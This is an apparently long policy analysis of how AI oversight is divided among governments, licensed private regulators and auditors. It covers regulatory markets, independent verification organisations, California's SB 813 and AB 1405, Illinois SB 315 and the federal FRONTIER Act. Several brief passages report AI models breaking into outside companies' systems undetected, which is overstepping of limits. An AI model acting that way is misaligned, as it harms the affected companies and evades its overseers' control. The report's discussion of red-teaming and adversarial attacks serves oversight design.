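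Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing in the money markets, which froze on 9 August 2007. The three authorities were discussing its problems by 14 August. The BBC broke the news of emergency support on the evening of 13 September. The authorities announced the support the next day, and customers queued to take out their savings. The government guaranteed the deposits only on 17 September. In its January 2008 report *The Run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for lacking clear leadership and for not having a guarantee ready.

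The memorandum was in effect an incomplete contract between public bodies. It described their roles, but no authority clearly had the power to make the final decision in an unforeseen situation. Hart and colleagues place residual control at the centre of contracting out, but it matters just as much when no private company is involved.

The division of functions was only part of the failure, though. The Treasury Committee put much of the blame on the FSA's own supervision, and so did the FSA's internal auditors in March 2008. The FSA assessed Northern Rock in early 2006, set no formal programme for reducing its risks, and allowed three years until the next full assessment. In the detection chain, the first probability was low. Better coordination would have sped up the rescue, but the supervisors had given no warning to pass on.

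The Financial Services Act 2012, which took effect in April 2013, abolished the FSA. It moved the supervision of banks' financial soundness to the Prudential Regulation Authority, then a subsidiary of the Bank of England, so that the Bank was again responsible for both supervision and emergency lending. A separate Financial Conduct Authority took over checking how financial firms treat their customers. Those checks are usually less urgent than dealing with a bank run, but the two regulators still need some of the same information, and Parliament gave them a legal duty to coordinate.

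## Regulatory markets, in which the state licenses private overseers

The regulators in those three cases were all public bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, want private organisations to do much of the regulating under government licence, an arrangement they call a regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) first described it for AI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) revised it. Hadfield and Clark both had positions at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, so they know the industry well but are not disinterested.

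### How the scheme works

1. The government decides what results it wants. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as keeping the public confident that roads are safe.
2. Private organisations, for-profit or not, apply for a licence to regulate. To get one, they have to show that their methods achieve the government's results.
3. The law obliges AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. They choose which one, and they can switch.
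4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them, and penalises those that don't. Its authority comes partly from its contract with the client and partly from the government, which allows it to collect fines.
5. The government measures each regulator's results. In banking, for example, it could audit random samples of transactions to see how much money laundering each regulator's clients let through.
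6. If a regulator's results are poor, the government attaches conditions to its licence, suspends it or withdraws it.

The regulators compete on price and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. The government also has to oversee the market itself, for instance by capping each regulator's market share, making it easy for clients to switch, and keeping regulators independent of the companies they oversee.

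Regulatory markets go beyond contracting out because the government still sets the goals but delegates the detailed standards, evaluation and routine enforcement. They are also unusual in that the government relies on the overseer's work, but the company being overseen chooses and pays the overseer.

Hadfield and Clark hope the market will be international. In their example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels of people to judge test cases. Each country can refuse to license regulators whose methods it distrusts, such as the panels or the training data audits. A company then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Governments can keep different goals without forcing every company to satisfy a separate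 regulator in each country.

### Drones and adversarial attacks

The original paper works through one case in detail, adversarial attacks on commercial drones. These drones use AI models to interpret camera images, and an attacker can cause a serious error by changing the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a model that had recognised the panda then labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. Some attacks require no access to the model, and others change physical objects in the camera's view.

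The licensing authority could be the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, or individual cities, which could accept each other's licences. Clark and Hadfield lean towards a new, specialised body because of the FAA's record with the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. The law would require companies that sell or use commercial drones to make sure that a licensed regulator oversees whoever developed the model.

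Suppose that some safety engineers leave an AI company and found such a regulator. To get a licence, they might have to show the authority how often attacks on the drones they oversee succeed, and submit to audits. A delivery company then hires them. They help it train its model on examples of attacks (adversarial training) and test the model against further attacks that they keep secret so that nobody can prepare for them. Adversarial training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work, so a regulator that finds a cheaper or less damaging method should win clients. The authority also stages its own attacks and compares the regulators' figures. A regulator that does well can apply for a broader licence, covering other types of model or aspects of drone safety.

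To make switching easy, the authority might require a regulator to give a departing client's test sets and results to the client's new regulator. This would reduce the reward for inventing a better test, because a competitor might soon have it too.

Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulatory market could start with a government pilot scheme under a new law, or with a consortium of drone companies that authorises the first regulators and later hands this role to a public agency.

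Drones suit the scheme well because they make many flights, most accidents would do limited damage, and officials can stage realistic attacks. But the rate of successful attacks is a less reliable measure than it looks, because it depends on how many people attack, how skilled they are, and whether anybody notices, so a regulator could have an excellent record simply because nobody attacked its clients.

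### What the revision changed

The basic scheme is the same in both papers, but the revision gives partly different reasons for it and replaces the main example.

The original emphasised that governments are slow, short of money and confined by national borders. The revision organises the argument around two deficits. The technical deficit is that rules on AI are not detailed enough for a developer to know what to build. The democratic deficit is that governments leave industry to fill in the detail, and so let private bodies make political choices.

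Hadfield and Clark direct much of this criticism at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One of its AI standards requires a company to adopt objectives such as fairness, but lets the company decide what fairness means and how to measure it. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. Members of the public have to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them. They don't object to private standards in general. The Franklin Institute, a private body, issued safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, and that raised no democratic problem because everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions on riverboats, whereas people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm.

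The new example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts licenses companies based on whether their work justifies high confidence that a model would not help terrorists and other non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The group decides what counts as "high confidence" and how good the attacks have to be. Hadfield and Clark expect it to develop more specific requirements, and perhaps metrics, as it gains experience.

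Officials could count successful attacks in the drone example, but in the bioweapon example they rely on experts' opinion of a testing company's methods, because counting attacks would mean waiting for real ones to happen.

The case for regulatory markets depends on four premises: governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI directly, they can state and measure the results they want, competition among private regulators improves their methods, and governments can supervise those regulators.

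### Whether governments lack the knowledge

Hadfield and Clark argue that even if an agency could recruit top engineers, those engineers would have little incentive or support to invent new regulatory tools. Private investors, they argue, could back several competing ideas and accept that some will fail.

The poorly funded US testing centre, CAISI, fits this description. But its British counterpart has far more money and tests frontier models before release, so a government's lack of knowledge depends partly on how much it chooses to spend. The British institute is only a partial counterexample, because testing models is easier than inventing ways to control them.

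A government that cannot write technical rules would still have to judge the organisations that do. Hadfield and Clark admit that it would need more technical experts, but they expect the job to be easier because it might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That could be true of hiring software or drones. The advantage is much smaller for frontier models, which so few companies build that the government might have as many regulators to supervise as developers.

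The stronger argument is that judging results takes less knowledge than devising methods. An official can count plane crashes without knowing how to design a wing, but this only helps if there are results to count.

### Whether rare catastrophes can be measured in advance

Governments can measure some outcomes well. Fraudulent payments and road accidents happen often enough for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's.

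They can also set precise targets for AI models. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. But the standard measures refusals rather than harm, so a model could meet it and still give one person the missing step in making a weapon.

Catastrophes are so rare that their absence says little about a regulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year if its regulator is good, and a 1 in 100 chance if its regulator is bad. Each regulator has five clients, and the government observes them for ten years, which makes 50 client-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is:

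- 0.999^50, or about 95%, for the good regulator
- 0.99^50, or about 60%, for the bad one

The bad regulator's clients are ten times as dangerous as the good regulator's, but they would probably go the whole decade without causing a catastrophe. If they did cause one, the government would discover that the regulator was bad only after the harm had occurred.

As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about 3/n. To show that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, the government would need about 3,000 client-years without a catastrophe. With five clients, that would take 600 years. A fleet of drones making 1,000 flights a day would provide as many trials in three days. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year even though developers keep releasing new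 models.

A government can instead measure things that might come before a catastrophe, such as dangerous capabilities, successful attacks on safeguards, and security breaches. These are more frequent than catastrophes, but somebody has to look for them. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress that nobody had detected this at the time. A private regulator that relied on Anthropic's incident reports would have recorded no breaches. If the government judged regulators by the number of breaches they recorded, those that searched hardest would look worst, as may have happened to the private prison in Tennessee.

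Someone also has to decide how closely such warning signs are related to catastrophes, and there have been too few catastrophes to check. So for the gravest risks, the government would license methods its experts believe in, without having measured whether they prevent catastrophes. That may well be better than letting developers judge themselves. But much of the scheme's appeal is that officials can judge the results without understanding the methods, and for these risks they couldn't.

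### Whether competition improves the methods

Competition between regulators should do what Hadfield and Clark expect if the government can measure safety. A regulator that cut corners would lose its licence, so it could win clients only by finding cheaper ways to reach the same standard. When the government can't measure safety, a regulator can also become cheaper by cutting corners. Hart and colleagues identified this problem in contracting out, and here the client may welcome the lower quality.

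A licence also sets only a minimum, so a regulator may gain little by exceeding it. The original paper suggests offering good publicity or temporary exclusive access to part of the market to regulators that raise standards. But a government would need to measure the improvement first.

England and Wales have tried something similar with lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 set up a public board that approves regulators, which then regulate the lawyers. Nine regulators had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote the original paper. New types of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators hardly changed their methods. Having several licensed regulators was not enough to make them compete, because most came from bodies that had long governed a single profession, such as solicitors, and a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had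 to requalify.

The obstacle to a regulatory market in frontier AI is that regulators would have few clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. A regulator might get half its income from one developer, and would then find it hard to be strict with that developer.

### Whether the state can supervise the regulators

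Aviation illustrates the risk of delegating oversight. The FAA had delegated much of its safety certification to Boeing's own staff before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In the 2014 fiscal year, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did the agency's work at manufacturers, and reviewed the work of nine of them. Private regulators would at least not be employees of the company they oversee, but the state would still need enough inspectors to check their work.

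Clark and Hadfield found a more hopeful example in medical devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private organisation, and officials check the auditors by observing some of their audits. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth suggests that manufacturers found the programme convenient, but it doesn't show that devices became safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge. The auditors also have an easier task than measuring outcomes, since they check companies against detailed quality-management standards.

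In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield had directed, invited 33 experts to discuss how to put regulatory markets into practice. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments needed clearer goals, more technical expertise and more responsive procedures, and that licensing systems, insurance and pilot projects also needed to be developed.

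Even a capable government may hesitate to withdraw a licence. If three regulators shared all the frontier developers, closing one could leave a third of the developers without an overseer, and the other two might not have the staff to take them on. US regulators had a similar problem with credit rating agencies, which were hard to punish because so many financial rules relied on their ratings. A public team could take over temporarily, but then the government would have to maintain the expertise it had hoped to buy.

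Hadfield and Clark also accept that their scheme cannot create political will. A government afraid of slowing its AI industry may tolerate lax regulators. After a serious accident, legislators may overreact and dictate technical details themselves.

### Voluntary versions: Dean Ball and Fathom

Two related proposals would encourage companies to accept private oversight rather than require them to. In one, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy researcher Dean Ball suggests that a US state license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and audit AI developers once a year. A developer that joined and passed would get a safe harbour: nobody in that state could sue it under tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

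Ball thinks judges and juries are poorly suited to settling technical disputes that divide leading experts. He also argues that the threat of lawsuits can encourage secrecy. A company may discover an unlikely danger that would be expensive to fix, and keep quiet about it so it can later say nobody could have foreseen the harm.

He expects some developers to look for the most lenient private body, and gives a hypothetical example of how the scheme would discourage this. In it, a private body secretly lets one developer skip an expensive defence against a known attack, and attackers then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The state withdraws the body's licence, so every developer the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits. The other developers can find another body, but the one that skipped the defence may struggle to.

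This gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a bad reputation, though they may not know about its secret deals. It also makes it harder for the state to withdraw the body's licence, because doing so penalises innocent companies too. In Ball's case, the investigation starts only after the theft. That delay may be acceptable for data theft, but much less so for a catastrophe.

The other proposal comes from Fathom, a non-profit headed by Andrew Freedman, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his own proposal. Governments set the outcomes, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) check whether AI products achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate entities, and that companies choose whether to take part. A product that passes earns a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so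 a court assumes it met the requirements unless the other side proves otherwise. Alternatively, the company can use the result as evidence in its defence. Several state bills and the federal FRONTIER Act draw on the IVO model.

Fathom's version gives the private body less power than Hadfield and Clark would. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that an IVO could not impose a meaningful penalty without cutting off its own revenue. Its main sanction is to refuse certification, which may lose it a client.

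| Proposal | Is joining voluntary? | Does certification reduce liability? | Can the private body impose penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | No, the law obliges companies to choose a regulator | The scheme includes no specific protection | Yes, including fines |
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Yes, and a developer can leave at any time | Yes, it blocks tort claims except over reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct | It can withdraw the developer's protection from lawsuits |
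| Fathom | Yes | Partly, through a presumption that opponents can rebut or through evidence in court | Only by refusing certification, according to Scholl |

Making the scheme voluntary reduces its coverage, because developers that stay out have no private overseer. It is hard to predict which developers would join, since careful ones would find it easiest to pass but careless ones would gain more from protection against lawsuits. This incentive is also weakest for the worst risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, so when a catastrophe would cost far more than its assets, the threat of being sued is limited, and so is the value of protection.

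### Whether political goals can be kept apart from technical methods

All three proposals assume that elected governments can choose the goals and leave the methods to specialists. In an interview summarised on Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* page, Hadfield and Freedman propose separating democratic goal-setting from technical rule-making. Freedman has argued elsewhere that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The idea is attractive because legislators would not need to understand the tests to decide how much risk to accept, and verifiers could report the risk without judging whether society should tolerate it.

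Scholl calls the idea simple but catastrophically flawed. He points out that vaccines have been politicized even though they are safe, and that Freedman does not explain why AI testing would fare better. He also thinks verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and otherwise compete on speed and cost, as credit rating agencies did before 2008.

His comparison with vaccines and the concern that the White House could mute CAISSI's findings are both about what politicians do with a finding once they have it. A private verifier has some protection, because it may hold licences in several countries and could survive losing one. But licensing also gives politicians a new way to apply pressure. A government that disliked a finding could threaten to revoke the verifier's licence and blame its methods, and few outsiders could tell whether the complaint was genuine.

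Political choices can also enter the finding itself. Suppose that testers try 200 times to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and succeed three times. Whether the model passes depends on how skilled the testers were, how much the answers added to what anyone can find online, and how much risk is acceptable. The first two questions are technical, but the third is political. Hadfield and Clark make a similar argument against ISO, saying that engineers should not settle what counts as discrimination by choosing a statistic. The argument applies equally to their own expert group, which would decide what "high confidence" means. The group would be part of a public licensing agency, so an accountable body would at least be making the choice. But voters and legislators might not notice that the choice was political.

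Freedman and Hadfield defended IVOs again in August 2026, mainly by pointing to conflicts of interest. They write that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. This is a good reason not to leave the verdict to AI developers, but it does not address Scholl's objection, because a verifier can be independent of the industry and still be vulnerable to the government that licenses it.

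A government could make the separation more realistic by stating, before testing begins, which result would block a release and who may overrule it. Legislators would then have to make the political choice openly. A verifier could report three successes in 200 attempts without having to decide whether three is too many.

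## How existing laws and bills divide the functions

Neither California nor Congress has written such a threshold into law. Legislators have focused on who may check AI developers, who approves the checkers and who sees the findings. The table compares the main laws and one federal bill.

| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who approves the checkers | Who gets the findings | Status |
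|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, within the law's requirements | The developer | Nobody | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State law, plus standards that working groups help to identify | An auditor or IVO, if a company hires one | Government Operations Agency | The company | Signed September 9, 2026; auditors must register from 2029 |
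| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within the law's requirements | A third party, every year | Nobody | Two state authorities; the public gets a summary | Passed the legislature in May 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | A third party, every year | Nobody | The developer, federal officials and participating states; the public gets a redacted copy | Bill; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
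| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (in addition) | Congress in general terms, the IVO in detail | A licensed IVO, reporting at least every six months | Commerce Department | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | Same bill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU law and European technical standards | The provider or, for some systems, a notified body | National authorities | The provider and, on request, the authorities | Law since 2024, but these duties do not apply yet |
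| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | EU law and a code of practice | The developer, and the Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | The Commission | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Outsiders may inspect, criticise and report, but the developer decides whether to release a model. The exception is some high-risk systems in the EU, which need an outsider's approval before release.

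### How California's liability shield disappeared

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, was originally a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of its successive versions. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. Each body would have submitted a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. It would then have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, there would have been a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

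This was delegation, because a private body's certificate would have changed the burden of proof in court. An accident victim could have lost their compensation because of a careless certificate.

The next version dropped the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs and put a new state commission in charge of them. By June 2026 the commission was also supposed to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the minimum state law requires and one for going well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, records the California Chamber of Commerce's objections that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields that use AI, and that nobody could tell whether their standards would be advice or regulation. The committee suggested having working groups draft the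 standards.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 has working groups but no commission. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

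That clause applies to any audit that follows such a standard, whether or not an IVO carries it out. Designation therefore gives an IVO no legal power that an ordinary auditor lacks. It shows customers that the state has examined the organisation's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, which may be useful to an insurer or a large buyer of AI systems. But developers can choose not to hire an IVO, including those that most need checking.

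The framework is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office states in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. However, the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a mandate.

### Why California did not require audits

California legislators tried several times to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, but the final version omitted this requirement. Bills on health care and companion chatbots lost similar provisions.

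The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a possible explanation in a letter from the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations. The four groups wrote that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards or rules of professional conduct. In its analysis, the committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how.

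The trade associations had other reasons to oppose audits, so their letter is not strong evidence about what stopped the earlier bills. But they described a real problem. If a legislature requires audits before competent auditors exist, companies will hire whoever is available, yet few people will train as auditors until audits are required. California chose to organise the supply of auditors first and leave the demand for later.

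California made one exception almost immediately, when Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. The law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). These chatbots have many users and their failures are often visible in conversation logs, so an auditor has more to examine than one assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

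### The auditor registry

AB 1405, the companion law, regulates auditors whether or not they want to become IVOs. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

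Under this definition, an auditor who checks whether OpenAI followed the framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol probably would not be covered, because they were evaluations rather than audits. The registry may therefore leave out the most technical part of oversight, although SB 813 lets an organisation become an IVO without doing compliance audits.

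Registered auditors have to follow these independence rules:

- They may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the company that could reasonably impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count by itself.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control system they helped to design.
- Staff may not look for a job with the company while they are auditing it.
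- Nobody may work on an audit whose subject they had a major role in as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, they can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of an offer may still influence them.

The rules also leave some difficult cases to the agency. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. If a registered auditor accepted similar free access, the agency would have to decide whether it was a financial interest or a normal part of giving an auditor access.

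Registration is also weaker than a licence. An auditor must describe its services, list its certifications and submit its operating procedures, but the law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. The board has long experience with conflicts of interest, but it may be less able to judge whether an accountant understood the AI system.

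The larger weakness is that the auditor does not have to give its report to anyone but the company. AB 1405 creates a public channel for complaints about auditors but none for their findings. An auditor could discover that a developer had ignored its own safety rules, record this accurately and keep the papers for the required ten years without any public body learning of it. By the interdependence test, the law separates auditing from the authority it needs.

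### The governor's order and the November report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the order directs the Government Operations Agency to publish its requirements for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, and to complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. An executive order can direct state agencies but cannot amend a statute, so auditors still have until 2029 to register.

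The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to state law:

- Frontier developers would have to accept an IVO on their premises.
- An IVO's standards would govern the verification of the safety documents that developers file.
- Developers would need a tested way to shut down their models.
- The definition of a reportable incident would cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

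The agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's recommendations. They include baseline state standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The report also recommends emergency shutdown powers and the power to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

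According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices under SB 53 because they have most of the technical expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The November report would reverse much of this division of work by taking standard-setting away from the companies and making outside verification compulsory. If legislators allowed only IVOs designated under SB 813 to do that verification, the designation, which is now optional, would become a licence to verify, and losing it could put an IVO out of business.

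Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report, which may explain why it resembles her proposal in separating public goals from private verification. Unlike regulatory markets, it would have the state write baseline standards instead of leaving the detail to competing regulators.

The report is advisory and changes no one's legal duties. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the legislature and his successor will decide whether to act on it.

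### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois created a demand for auditors, which California had avoided doing. SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Like SB 53, it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, but from 2028 they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists it among existing state statutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

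The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the company must publish a summary. So someone who can act on a finding is more likely to learn of it than under AB 1405.

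Illinois does not license the auditors. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for AI safety. A financial auditor can look up how to confirm a bank balance, whereas an AI auditor has to decide for itself what evidence would show that a developer's defences against misuse work. A developer can therefore hire an auditor that asks for little evidence.

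California and Illinois each provide a different part of an oversight system. An Illinois developer could choose an IVO designated by California, which would give the public some assurance of the auditor's competence, but SB 315 does not require this.

### Two kinds of checker in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, groups developers by size and gives different kinds of work to different checkers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer and has to publish reports on its models. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

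Large developers have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether they followed it. As in Illinois, the auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

Very large developers need both this audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. The IVO has to judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. This assessment would cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

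Suppose a framework requires a company to test its defences against biological misuse once a year. A company that does so passes the compliance audit, but an IVO could still conclude that yearly testing is far too infrequent if the company releases a new model every two months.

An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June under a different name, would have had licensed IVOs do both jobs for every large developer. Limiting the licence to the harder job, judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate, makes sense by the contractibility test. A compliance auditor compares conduct with a written promise, so a second auditor can check the work by looking at the same records. Adequacy is a matter of judgement, so a customer has more trouble recognising poor work and more reason to want a regulator to vet the supplier in advance. Compliance audits can only be checked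 this way if the company's framework is precise, and most current frameworks are not. The bill tries to fix that by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

### What counts as acceptable

An IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

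That gives a private body much of the political choice that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives. If the model were likely to speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives, one IVO might accept the risk. Another might reject it because the people who would die did not agree to the gamble, or because the estimates are too uncertain to compare. More thorough testing of the model would not settle their disagreement.

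An organisation applying for a licence must submit its proposed methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate, with advice from expert panels if needed. An accountable official therefore approves the method, although the IVO applies it. Two IVOs with different approved methods could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This discourages lenient assessments, but it could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every imaginable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to find the serious ones.

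The IVO recommends corrections but cannot impose them. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do. After that, the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. If the developer breaks the rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model by emergency order.

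The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Having a different IVO repeat the work could expose a careless verifier, but the bill does not require such checks.

### Who is responsible for a subcontractor's mistake

No single firm is likely to have experts in biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and corporate governance. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment. Subcontractors must meet the same requirements as the IVO on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO must name its proposed subcontractors when it applies for a licence. The IVO remains fully responsible for the assessment and the report.

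This is a good way to keep responsibility clear. If a biology laboratory misses a danger, the IVO cannot excuse itself to the Under Secretary by saying that biology was the laboratory's job. The IVO also has a reason to check the laboratory's work, because it could lose its own licence.

Information can still get lost. The laboratory may find an odd result that matters only alongside something the cybersecurity team has seen. The IVO has a reason to bring the two teams together because it is responsible, but no rule can guarantee that it will recognise the connection.

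The bill also limits what "fully responsible" means by giving licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent IVO might lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. The immunity clause mentions only IVOs, so it is unclear whether subcontractors have the same protection.

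The argument for the immunity is that a catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, so without protection few organisations would take the work and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the immunity also removes one of the few incentives for careful work that do not depend on the regulator noticing a problem. The section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so the main incentive left is the threat of revocation.

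### Whether there will be enough IVOs

Existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. If only one qualified, every very large developer would still have to hire an IVO within the year, even though that one might be too small to assess them all.

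To monitor some of these problems, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report to Congress every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market, and how independent they are of the AI industry. The GAO would also recommend changes to protect their independence. It has no stake in the market and could notice, for instance, that two IVOs earn most of their income from the same developer, but it could not fix the problem itself. The first report would be due within a year of the law's enactment, when there might be only a few IVOs to study.

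The federal bill would require applicants to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, while California's SB 813 focuses on an IVO's independence from the company it is assessing. The broader requirement would exclude a firm that assesses one developer and sells consulting to that developer's rivals. It would also reduce the number of qualified applicants, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

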